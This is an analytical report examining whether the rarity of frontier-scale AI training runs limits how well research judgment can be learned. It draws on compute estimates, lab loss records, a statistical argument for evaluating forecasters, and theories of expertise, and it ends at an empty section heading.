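# Whether the scarcity of frontier-scale training runs limits how well research judgment can be learned

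## The argument and the ideas it rests on

An AI lab has to settle most of a large model's design before training starts. When preparing its largest model yet, the lab's researchers must choose the architecture (which computing blocks the network has and how they connect), the data mix (how much web text, code, mathematics and other data it will train on) and the size (how many parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has). Training will tie up a large share of the lab's chips for weeks or months, so the lab can do it only once. If the researchers choose poorly, they find out only after the money is spent, and they never see what the rejected designs would have produced.

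Research judgment, or research taste, is skill at making such choices. Human researchers acquire it slowly, by seeing what works. Because AI systems can study far more results than any person can, some researchers expect them to develop better judgment. But the largest training runs are rare, so an AI system with data from millions of small experiments may still have almost no examples of the decisions that matter most.

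### What a training run produces

A training run is one complete execution of the process that fits a model to data. For a language model, the process begins with pretraining. The network goes through a very large body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimizer then adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that it would give the actual next token a higher probability. Pretraining produces a base model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

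Pretraining loss is the measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Over N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually stood at position i. A model that gave every actual token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of ln 10, about 2.30; at one in eight the loss falls to 2.08. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity. OpenAI recently published it for 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026).

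After pretraining, labs usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models gain much of their ability to reason at length and carry out multi-step work this way, so a low loss is only part of what a lab wants from a base model. According to the essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), weak models get better at mathematics and code as they get better at predicting general web text, but this correlation weakens as models grow, because advanced mathematics is so rare on the web. The essay's author warns that much of it is tacit knowledge from training models and may be wrong in details. The outcome of a run, meaning whatever the finished run reveals about the choices behind it, therefore includes both the loss and what later training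 can make of the base model.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, counted in FLOP. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. With a fixed amount of compute, a lab can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The same essay compares the choice to a telescope, where a wider aperture and a longer exposure both gather more light.

This report uses 10²⁷ operations as a round figure for the largest training run to date. A frontier-scale run is one within a factor of ten of the largest, so it uses at least 10²⁶ operations. The lab that did the largest run might also do near-frontier experiments, which are test runs at about 1% of that compute, or 10²⁵ operations. A small run uses at most a thousandth of the compute of a frontier-scale run. GPT-3 was very large for its time but would now be a small run. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*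 (2026), Magic, a company with far fewer chips than the biggest labs, reports training a base model on around half of GPT-3's compute for about $0.5 million, then scaling up tenfold for about $4 million. At the larger run's price per operation, 10²⁷ operations would cost roughly $2.5 billion, which is why a lab makes only a single attempt at a run that size.

### Judgment as prediction

Recent work on AI systems mostly narrows research judgment to a task that can be scored, which is predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) test whether language models can predict which of two competing research ideas, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, performed better on a set of benchmarks. An idea that wins on four out of five benchmarks counts as the better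 one, and a forecast is correct if it picked that idea.

Prediction matters to research because experiments use compute. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental taste of AI systems with that of human experts, points out that anyone who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it and can save the compute for experiments whose results are uncertain. A lab that can do only one large run depends on prediction even more, because it cannot run the alternatives at full size.

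The narrow definition leaves out the ability to come up with good ideas, which a system could lack even if it forecasts well among options that others give it. *rTaste* (2026) defines taste as telling in advance which questions and experiments deserve the effort, and its research agents had to come up with the experiments themselves. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) also separates forecasting from choosing the next direction in the middle of a project. The omission matters less for the lab in the opening example, because most of the candidate designs have already been proposed and the remaining task is to predict which will do best.

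### The argument from volume

The optimistic view, which Wen and colleagues put forward as a hypothesis, is that language models could acquire research intuition more efficiently than people, who develop it through experience. Models could take in countless papers and experimental results, and perhaps find patterns too subtle for a person to notice. Their results make this plausible. The 25 specialists they recruited as a human baseline had written an average of 18.6 papers each. Their system, trained on 6,000 comparisons between ideas, predicted better than the specialists did. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) starts from the same premise, that researchers form useful intuitions from patterns across prior work, and provides 11,488 labelled pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards for models to learn from.

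Besides published papers, AI systems can learn from experiment records. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), language models use knowledge from earlier experiments to predict the results of proposed changes, and the evaluation uses more than 2,600 experiment records from nine research settings. The paper recommends collecting more such data to train future predictors. As AI agents run more experiments, the records will accumulate, and an AI system can study all of them. If judgment improves with the number of outcomes a learner has seen, AI systems should develop much better judgment than people.

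Those experiments were small, though. The 2,600 records represent a little over 171,000 hours on H100 chips, or about 65 chip-hours per record. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the whole collection comes to roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations, less than the single run that produced GPT-3.

### The objection

Thane Ruthenis made an early version of the objection on the online forum LessWrong around the turn of 2024 to 2025. In a comment on the post *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI*, Ruthenis wrote that "tricks that work on smaller scales often don't generalize to larger scales." Ruthenis added that the reverse is also common, and that choosing the wrong trick ruins a training run that may cost millions of dollars. Ruthenis was arguing against the idea that AI would soon speed up AI research dramatically. On this view, running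 ten times as many small experiments would not produce ten times the progress.

Another participant replied that both claims about tricks were mostly false in practice, citing studies in which newer algorithms beat older ones at both small and large scale. Ruthenis then narrowed the claim, saying that newer methods may win at every size but that the margin can be far wider in large models. A method that improves a small run by 5%, for example, could improve a large one by 80%. This claim is harder to dismiss, because a lab that can make only a limited number of changes needs to know which ones will help most at full size, and it can't learn that just from knowing that newer methods beat older ones.

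Ruthenis was writing about the pace of research. Applied to how AI systems learn judgment, the same worry becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Outcomes of frontier-scale runs are few.
2. Some consequences of a research choice cannot be seen in small runs.
3. Good judgment about a kind of decision needs outcomes of that kind.
4. AI systems have no other source of such outcomes.

If all four hold, AI systems face the same small-sample problem as human researchers on the most consequential decisions. They could still be much better than people at the many choices that small runs settle. Research also takes more than judgment. A participant in the same LessWrong discussion who took AI speed-ups more seriously reported that most people with relevant experience rate fast execution about as highly as taste, or higher.

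#### Few outcomes

How much a lab can learn from frontier-scale training depends on both the number of runs and how much each one reveals. A lab that changes the architecture, data and size together, then trains once, gets one final result and cannot easily tell which change was responsible. It also gets thousands of measurements during the run, but how much these make up for the missing comparisons is a separate question.

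#### Consequences that small runs hide

A small run could mislead in several ways, one of which involves the assumptions that designers build into an architecture. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that a small model lacks the capacity to learn the full structure of its data, so it benefits when designers build in part of that structure by hand. The hand-built part never matches real data exactly, so a more general design does better with enough compute and data. A lab that compared the two designs only in small runs would therefore rank them in the wrong order for large ones.

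Ruthenis gave reinforcement learning as another example in the same discussion. A base model as weak as GPT-2 would almost never solve a hard problem, so training would have nothing to reward. If its chance of success is one in a million, 100 attempts at each of 1,000 problems have about a 90% chance of producing no correct answers, in which case the lab will conclude that the method is useless. With a base model that succeeds one time in ten, the same method gets about ten successes per problem to learn from. Researchers call a capability emergent when it is near chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones.

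Changes can also interfere with each other. In Ruthenis's example, a new method needs the network's internal state in one format, but the lab already uses a trick that speeds up training by keeping that state in another. Each works alone, but the lab has to drop one unless someone finds a clever workaround. This is a weaker case for the premise than the other two, since a small run of the complete system would also expose the conflict.

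None of this shows that small runs are a poor guide in general. Improvements are usually measured by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which they cut the compute needed to reach the same performance. Suppose one change has a gain of 1.3 at every size, while another has a gain of 1.1 at 10²² operations that rises by 10% with each tenfold increase in compute. The first looks better at 10²², but by 10²⁷ the second has a gain of about 1.77. The second is a scale-dependent improvement, one whose gain grows or shrinks as runs get larger. Yet a researcher who had measured it at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² would have found gains of 0.91, 1.0 and 1.1, and could have extrapolated the rise. Labs rely on this kind of extrapolation, using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that give loss as a function of model size, data or compute. The premise therefore requires effects that are absent from small runs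 and can't be predicted from the trend across them. Evidence on this comes from real scale-dependent improvements, emergent capabilities and the record of predicting large runs from small ones.

The history of AI progress is another, rougher check on the argument. Human researchers have worked under the shortage of frontier-scale runs for years. If it were severe, we would expect progress to have suffered as the largest runs grew more expensive.

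#### Outcomes of the same kind

How scarce the relevant outcomes are depends on which decisions count as the same kind. If choosing a data mix for a small model and choosing one for a frontier-scale model are the same kind, millions of outcomes bear on the lab's choice and there is no shortage. Wen and colleagues built their system on the assumption that knowledge carries over between cases. For an idea with no exact precedent, it searches for papers on related ideas and on the idea's components. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, knowledge from one research setting improved predictions in others. This is evidence of transfer between tasks, but it does not establish that knowledge transfers to scales a thousand or more times larger, which is what the lab needs. The main evidence here comes from tests of AI systems that predict research outcomes, and the sizes of the experiments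 in those tests matter as much as the scores.

#### Other sources

The last premise, that AI systems face the same shortage of large runs as human researchers, is the most specific to AI. Labs keep much of what they learn from these runs, including the failures, in private records. An AI system inside a lab could read every log of every large run the lab has done, which few if any employees have time to do. It could also draw on near-frontier experiments or perhaps on theory. Human researchers can in principle use the same sources, so whether the premise holds depends on how much more AI systems can learn from the same few runs.

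## How many frontier-scale runs there are

Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so counts of large training runs rely on estimates. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates training compute for "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, state of the art, expensive to train, widely used or historically important. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first notable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

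To make the projection, Epoch AI assumed that the largest run would keep growing by a factor of 4.6 a year and the number of notable models by 18% a year. It then distributed each year's models across sizes roughly as in past years. More cautious assumptions about investment and competition gave 10 models by the start of 2027, and bolder ones gave 80.

The newest evidence suggests that 30 may be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some of them much less. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), these include models that advanced the frontier of capability. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who had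 guessed that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, replied to that post and cut the guess to roughly a quarter of that. Nesov also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models to have used more.

Epoch AI's dataset also misses some runs, because it excludes models that developers never reveal and counts a base model and everything a lab later builds on it as one entry.

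### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

The number of models above 10²⁶ operations is growing quickly partly because 10²⁶ is getting smaller relative to the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about 18 months, and by then a run that set the record is no longer frontier-scale. The largest run is now about 10²⁷ operations, so 10²⁶ is right at the cut-off. After three more years of the same growth, the largest run would be about 10²⁹, a thousand times the size of a 10²⁶ run. Epoch AI projects that nearly 70 models a year will be added above 10²⁶ between 2027 and 2030, but researchers would learn little from most of them about what happens at full size.

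Counting runs relative to the largest one gives a steadier number than counting those above a fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research organisation GovAI, forecasts 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth. It also forecasts between 45 and 148 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI gives a lower count of models close in scale to the largest run. Historically, the median year had three notable models within a factor of ten of that run. A weak upward trend of 11% a year would bring the number to 11 in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. Epoch AI's count may be lower because GovAI counts foundation models in general. The difference matters little here, because the total for 2025 to 2028 is about 30 runs on Epoch AI's trend and about 60 on GovAI's, both far below the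 6,000 comparisons behind Wen and colleagues' predictor.

### What two labs have published

The loss records that OpenAI and Anthropic released in November and December 2026 allow a more direct count. OpenAI's record covers the 13 models that Cotra and Denain analysed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That curve has at least 13 points, judging by 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article that names ten released models and three internal ones. Together, the two records cover at least 26 models in about four years, or a little over three per lab each year.

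The number of separate pretraining runs is probably smaller. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, and so do OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which suggests that each group shares a base model. Counting each group once reduces the count from 26 to 22. Nesov suspects that both labs also do continued pretraining, in which they train an existing base model on more data instead of starting again. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with extra training. Comparing two points on the same run can show the effect of more data but not of a different architecture.

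Most of this year's Claude models used little compute, so not all of these runs were frontier-scale either. But a public count misses models like the three internal ones.

Nobody outside the labs can learn much from the combined record. They can't tell from a loss figure which architecture or data mix produced it. Figures from different labs are also hard to compare because the score depends partly on the training data and on how a model splits text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. "Labs rarely share this kind of data," Kaplan writes. They usually keep even their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家, and McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic has no access to other developers' figures. Before publishing OpenAI's record, Pachocki weighed the drawback that it shows competitors where the company stands.

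Labs keep the details of their runs secret, so each lab has complete records of only part of an already small sample. If GovAI's figure of 15 runs a year were divided equally among five labs, each would see three runs in full. An AI system trained on one lab's private records would have those three plus whatever it could infer about the other twelve.

### Why labs do so few

The largest runs cost billions of dollars and take a long time. *gw's Shortform* (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest ones. If each takes four months, a cluster of chips can fit three a year, provided it does nothing else. Epoch AI also found that training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 large language models released since 2020, each among the five largest when it came out.

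That growth should stop soon, because a very long run wastes the chance to start later with better tools. By Epoch AI's estimates, algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, and hardware delivers about 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Together they make a dollar go about four times as far each year. Suppose a lab has a fixed finish date and trains for T years with the tools available at the start. What it gets for its money is then proportional to

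T × e^(−gT)

where g is the yearly rate of improvement, here ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.40. The first factor rewards a longer run and the second penalises an earlier start. The product is largest at T = 1/g, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 months, and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around 2027. A cluster that did runs of that length would complete about one a year.

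Labs schedule frontier-scale runs one at a time and sometimes put them off. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November 2026 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic did so for security and alignment reasons, but the delay also postpones whatever it will learn from the run.

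OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, a larger pretraining run would have taken months and used too much of the compute OpenAI needed for experiments, so OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the stage after pretraining that includes reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss record as showing little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except that GPT-4.5 was larger. gw calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. If any of those failures were abandoned runs, OpenAI's staff learned from outcomes that no public count includes.

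Labs could get results from more full-size runs if they trained smaller models. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one run, because algorithms are improving so quickly. A lab with enough chips for 10²⁸ operations a year could do ten runs of 10²⁷ or two hundred of 5 × 10²⁵. With two hundred runs, full-size results would hardly be scarce. But better algorithms would also make larger models more powerful, and a lab in a race has a strong reason to train them.

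### What the rest of the research budget buys

Labs spend a small part of their research computing budgets on the runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated the share for three companies. OpenAI's final runs took 9.6% of its research and development compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

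The Chinese figures became available because both companies went public in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu matched each spending period to the models released one quarter later, since a lab pays for a model's development before its release. They converted each model's operation count, taken from Epoch AI's database, into dollars by assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pretraining, that the chips ran at 15% to 35% of their peak speed. They calculated the error margins by repeating the conversion 50,000 times with different values from these ranges.

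Those margins are wide. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and its cost could be from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research spending on Hailuo.

If one final run takes 10% of a lab's research compute, the other 90% is enough for nine more runs of the same size, or for 900 near-frontier experiments that each use 1% of the final run's compute. The table applies the same arithmetic to the three estimates, treating each company's final runs as a single run.

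| Company | Final runs' share of spending | Rest of budget as full-size runs | Rest of budget as experiments at 1% of full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 9.4 | 942 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | 3.4 | 342 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | 7.1 | 713 |

These are upper limits, because labs also spend the remainder on synthetic data, basic research, many much smaller tests and models they never release. The shares also measure money, while the example depends on the number of operations. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments got half as many operations per dollar, the 900 would fall to 450, and if only a third of the money went to near-frontier experiments, it would fall further to 150.

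Even 150 is far more than one. If the final run occupies all of a lab's chips for 100 days, an experiment at 1% of full size would take one day on all of them or ten days on a tenth of them. A lab could test a change to the architecture several times, alone and combined with other changes, which it could never do at full size. So the first premise is right about the outcomes of full-size runs, but much weaker for runs a hundredth of that size. How serious the shortage is depends on how much can go wrong between 1% of full size and full size.

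Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn what works from the leaders through publications and rumours, or by studying a rival's model or training on its output. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation but Z.ai's share doesn't, and the three companies compared are too few to settle the question. If the effect is real, some of what a lab learns from its largest runs reaches others despite the secrecy.

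### Reinforcement learning on the same base model

The count depends considerably on whether a lab's later training runs are included as separate large outcomes. A lab can take one base model through reinforcement learning many times, with different tasks, graders and lengths of training. Epoch AI's dataset would count all the results as one model. For example, it lists V3 and R1, both from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, as a single entry because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3.

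This is too strict for decisions about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Someone learning to do that stage well gets a new, large outcome from each attempt, even if the base model never changes. Because the attempts share a starting point, comparing them is also cleaner than comparing two models that differ in everything.

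Reinforcement-learning runs are much less useful for decisions about pretraining. Ten runs on one base model can show how much that model can improve, but not whether another architecture or data mix would have made a better base. To learn that, a lab has to put several base models through the same post-training. Anthropic recently post-trained four models of increasing size, from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, in the same batch, according to 机器之心. This lets it compare base models, although each had to be pretrained first.

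These extra outcomes have taken relatively little compute so far. Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5, post-training used only a small part of a model's total compute. If a reinforcement-learning run takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining, a lab can do ten with the compute needed for one new base model. This advantage shrinks as labs scale up post-training, and reinforcement-learning runs that used as much compute as pretraining would be just as rare as pretraining runs.

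## What one large run can teach

A frontier-scale run produces much more data than its final result. As the model trains, the lab records the loss at every step, saves checkpoints (copies of the parameters at intermediate points) and tests many of them on benchmarks. But all of these measurements describe a single combination of choices, so they don't count as separate outcomes toward the third premise's requirement for outcomes of the same kind. To find out whether one of the choices was right, the lab needs a second run that differs only in that choice, and labs almost never do one at full size.

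### Measurements and comparisons

Even unusually open projects provide far more measurements than comparisons between models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The team published 380 checkpoints and 58 training logs, but most of these record successive stages of the same six models.

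Four of the six had the same recipe and the same 22 trillion tokens of pretraining data, so comparing them is much cleaner than comparing two commercial models. One is a dense model, which uses all of its roughly 32 billion parameters on every token, and another is a sparse model, which uses fewer than 5 billion of its 36 billion. The sparse model nearly matched the dense one, but it also has a new attention mechanism, a new attention gate, 48 layers instead of 64, and half the width. The result is good evidence for the combined design, but by itself it can't show whether the new gate helped.

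These runs also took fairly little compute to repeat. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining the dense model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 0.4% of the compute used in the largest run to date.

### Ten changes and one result

Suppose a lab makes ten changes to its last recipe and trains a larger model. Let b be the loss that the old recipe would have reached at the new size, and let d₁ to d₁₀ be the effects of the changes. In the simplest case, the effects just add up and there is no noise:

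L = b + d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀

The lab learns only L from the run. It has never trained the old recipe at the new size, so b is unknown along with the ten effects, which leaves one equation in eleven unknowns. Separating the effects takes eleven runs, for example one with the old recipe and ten that each add a single change. At about $2.5 billion each, these would cost over $27 billion. Real changes also interact, and allowing each of the 45 pairs its own effect raises the number of runs to 56.

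Labs don't start from nothing, because they test changes in smaller runs first. Suppose those tests have estimated each of the ten effects with an independent error of the same size, σ, and a scaling law gives b exactly. The large run then reveals the sum of the effects, and the remaining variance of each estimate is

σ² − σ⁴/(10σ²) = 0.9σ²

The lab now knows exactly how much the ten changes achieved together, but its uncertainty about each one, measured by standard deviation, has fallen by only about 5%.

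A large run that combines ten changes is much more informative if nine are already well understood and only one is doubtful, because the lab can then work out the doubtful change's effect from the result. A lab can therefore learn more from a large run by including fewer untested changes, but it gives up whatever the omitted changes would have gained.

### Comparisons inside a run

Checkpoints let a lab compare some training choices without repeating the whole run. The lab can resume training from the same checkpoint twice, changing one thing the second time. The largest K2 model had 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and then about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, a stage with longer and more carefully selected documents. A second version of mid-training would take about an eighth as many tokens as pretraining did.

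The K2 team learned several things about the later stages of training by starting them from different checkpoints. For two of the smaller models, reinforcement learning on code worked better from a checkpoint that had already trained on mathematics. For the smallest model, mathematics training from a late checkpoint made the outputs lose variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and code. A lab can't compare architectures this way, because it fixes the architecture before the first training step.

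Loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss, show how informative a comparison within one run can be. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model had roughly 20 spikes during training. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batch of data that had triggered it, which worked. The PaLM researchers were also able to rule out the data as the sole cause without training a second model. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) recounts that the spikes did not recur when they fed the same batches to the model from different checkpoints.

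Developers have traced spikes in other runs to several different causes:

- In *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), two spikes at the start of training came from sequences with very little variety, such as one token repeated throughout. Sixteen small dips in each phase came from duplicate documents, which sat at about the same place in each of the 16 parts of the data.
- In *COPUS*, some spikes followed increases in batch size. The learning rate rose at once, but the optimizer's running average still reflected the earlier gradients, so for a few steps the updates were too large.

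A large run also gives a team practice at deciding when to intervene. *K2-V2* (2025), about an earlier model from the K2 team, counts loss spikes in the run's abandoned branches as well as its final one. Most came in the first 40% of training, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint only for wide spikes. Someone who looks after such a run may face this decision many times and soon see whether the loss recovers. The spikes are not independent, because they share a model and a codebase, but they still provide far more feedback than the single result the run gives about its architecture.

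### How many outcomes it takes to check a judge

Besides learning from outcomes, a lab needs them to find out whose judgment to trust. Suppose a researcher or an AI system predicts whether each large run will beat a target, and half the runs do. A judge who is right 70% of the time would be very useful, but could take a long time to tell apart from someone flipping a coin. If the lab accepts a 5% risk of trusting a coin-flipper and wants an 80% chance of recognising the real judge, the number of independent yes-or-no outcomes it needs is about

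n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 36.5

The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Rounding up gives 37 outcomes, and the judge passes by getting at least 24 right.

A lab that sees three frontier-scale runs in full each year would need more than 12 years to collect enough outcomes to tell whether someone's predictions are better than chance. By then, the early predictions would be about methods no longer in use. The number of outcomes needed depends heavily on how good the judge is. Eight are enough to recognise a judge who is right 90% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time needs about 153. With so few runs, a lab could notice an outstanding judge but not one who is only somewhat better than chance.

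The lab could speed up the test by asking for numerical forecasts, because missing the final loss by 1% and missing it by 10% count the same in a yes-or-no score. Asking for many forecasts about each run helps less, because one unexpected problem can make most of them wrong together. The lab could also test the judge on near-frontier experiments. If it does 150 of these for each final run, it can easily get 37 outcomes. It would then know how good the judge is at 1% of full size, but would have to assume that the skill carries over to full-size runs.

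### OpenAI's account of GPT-4.5

OpenAI has described one large run, the training of GPT-4.5, in some detail. It released the model in February 2025, and its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) called the model OpenAI's largest yet. Three members of the team discussed the training in a video that April, and Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* and Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* reproduce parts of what they said.

The team spent about a year preparing for the run. It did "a number of very large de-risking runs" and studied whether the benefit of each planned change would persist as the model grew. It still started the run with unsolved problems. No single cluster had enough chips, so the team trained across several, and the new hardware failed often in the early months. At first the projected training time was as long as two years.

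One fault crashed the run about once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it "very easy to dismiss", according to a team member quoted by Lockwood. The team was also dealing with several other symptoms that seemed to be separate bugs. When its members voted on the most likely cause, "the one that turned out to be the bug got the least votes". The bug was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the open-source library on which much AI software depends. OpenAI ran mostly specialised code but used PyTorch for operations that mattered little to speed, and so it used a part of the library that most users never reach. Someone found the faulty line by reading the code, and fixing it removed all the symptoms.

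The engineers could identify the cause from one run because the fault left evidence in the code, though their experience had not helped them pick it. The fix was also a clean test, since the same run continued with one thing changed and the crashes stopped. The story doesn't show how often such votes go wrong, because people are more likely to retell a surprising case. The team said that when the run looked bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time, and one member compared reading the noisy signals to reading tea leaves.

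Much of what OpenAI learned about engineering from GPT-4.5 also applied to training other models. GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people, but afterwards the company could have retrained GPT-4 with far fewer, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* (2025). The team also refined its methods for fitting scaling laws and concluded that the supply of data now limited its best models more than compute did.

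The lessons about design were vaguer, at least in public. The team was surprised by how differently parts of its work scaled. Some changes it made during the run also helped more than expected. It could judge these changes by comparing the loss with the earlier trend, but it had no copy of the model that kept training without them.

People also disagreed about what the result meant. The team thought scaling had worked, because the lower loss brought more common sense and abilities nobody had predicted. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", arguing that it was not interesting enough to justify its cost. OpenAI charged 15 times as much per input token for it as for GPT-4o. Cotra and Denain have since described a faster fall in pretraining loss, which counts against Lockwood's reading, but their evidence comes from later models. In early 2025, the outcome of this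 one run was compatible with both views.

### Two theories of learning from experience

Psychologists and organisation theorists who have studied other fields differ on how much repetition people need to learn from experience. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying experts with excellent intuition, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of confident professionals. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for reliable intuition. The cues an expert can notice must have stable relationships with what happens next, and the expert must have enough opportunity to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

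Chess meets both conditions. Masters take about 10,000 hours to reach their level and can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Fire commanders build a similar store over more than a decade, and usually think of one plausible plan, imagine carrying it out and adjust it if they foresee a problem. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. In research that Kahneman and Klein cite, experts did no better than newspaper readers, because events on that scale are too complex to forecast.

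Frontier-scale training probably meets the first condition, since loss falls with compute regularly enough for labs to fit formulas to it. It clearly fails the second, because feedback takes months, comes a few times a year and rarely shows which choice caused the result.

Kahneman and Klein also warn about what they call fractionated expertise, where someone is skilled at some tasks in a field but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may be good at predicting whether a company's products will sell but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced. People find it hard to notice where their skill ends, and success at the familiar task makes them overconfident about the unfamiliar one. A researcher with years of feedback from small runs could be in this position when designing a very large one.

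Statistical prediction has the same problem. In 136 studies that compared clinical judgment with formulas, the formulas were more accurate in 63 and the clinicians in only 8, with no clear difference in the rest. The formulas' advantage was that they detected weak cues and used them consistently. But building a formula requires many similar cases, as well as conditions stable enough that it won't soon be obsolete, and frontier-scale runs provide neither.

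This supports the third premise well, but it applies mainly to intuition, meaning judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. A person who works out an answer step by step may not need to have seen many similar cases. Even for intuition, Kahneman and Klein allow some of the cases to be imagined. They think experienced fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought.

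Imagined cases are central to the other theory. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organisations can learn from events too rare to provide a sample. They can examine the event in more detail and consider several interpretations of it, or they can simulate experience by studying near misses and working out how things might have gone differently. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1 rev2* (2022) draws on this work when it recommends treating a unique accident as a detailed story instead of a single data point. The nuclear and aviation industries have few accidents to learn from, so they investigate each in great detail and also look for warning signs in near accidents (National Academies, *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management*, 2004).

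The PyTorch bug fits this theory well. Investigating one run closely was enough, and more runs with the same fault would have added little. The PaLM researchers went further by loading another checkpoint to see what effect the same data had, whereas an accident investigator has to imagine how a flight would have gone in different conditions.

But a detailed story can be wrong. March and colleagues distinguish reliable learning, in which members of an organisation come to share an interpretation, from valid learning, in which the interpretation helps them predict and control what happens. After a successful run with ten changes, a lab's researchers could all credit the new data mix when the architecture was responsible. The loss curve would not reveal the mistake, and their agreement would make it harder to notice.

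How much a lab can learn from one run therefore depends on whether the run contains evidence of the cause. Crashes and spikes leave traces that engineers can follow or replay, so the third premise is mostly false for them. The premise is much stronger for architecture and the original data mix, because judging those choices requires knowing how a different model would have turned out, and no amount of detail about the existing model can show that. For these choices, the lab has to rely on simulated experience. It can hold what Klein calls a premortem, in which the team imagines that the project has failed and everyone writes down reasons why. It can also train the alternatives at a smaller size, but this only helps if the design that wins there would also win at full size.

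## Improvements whose value changes with scale

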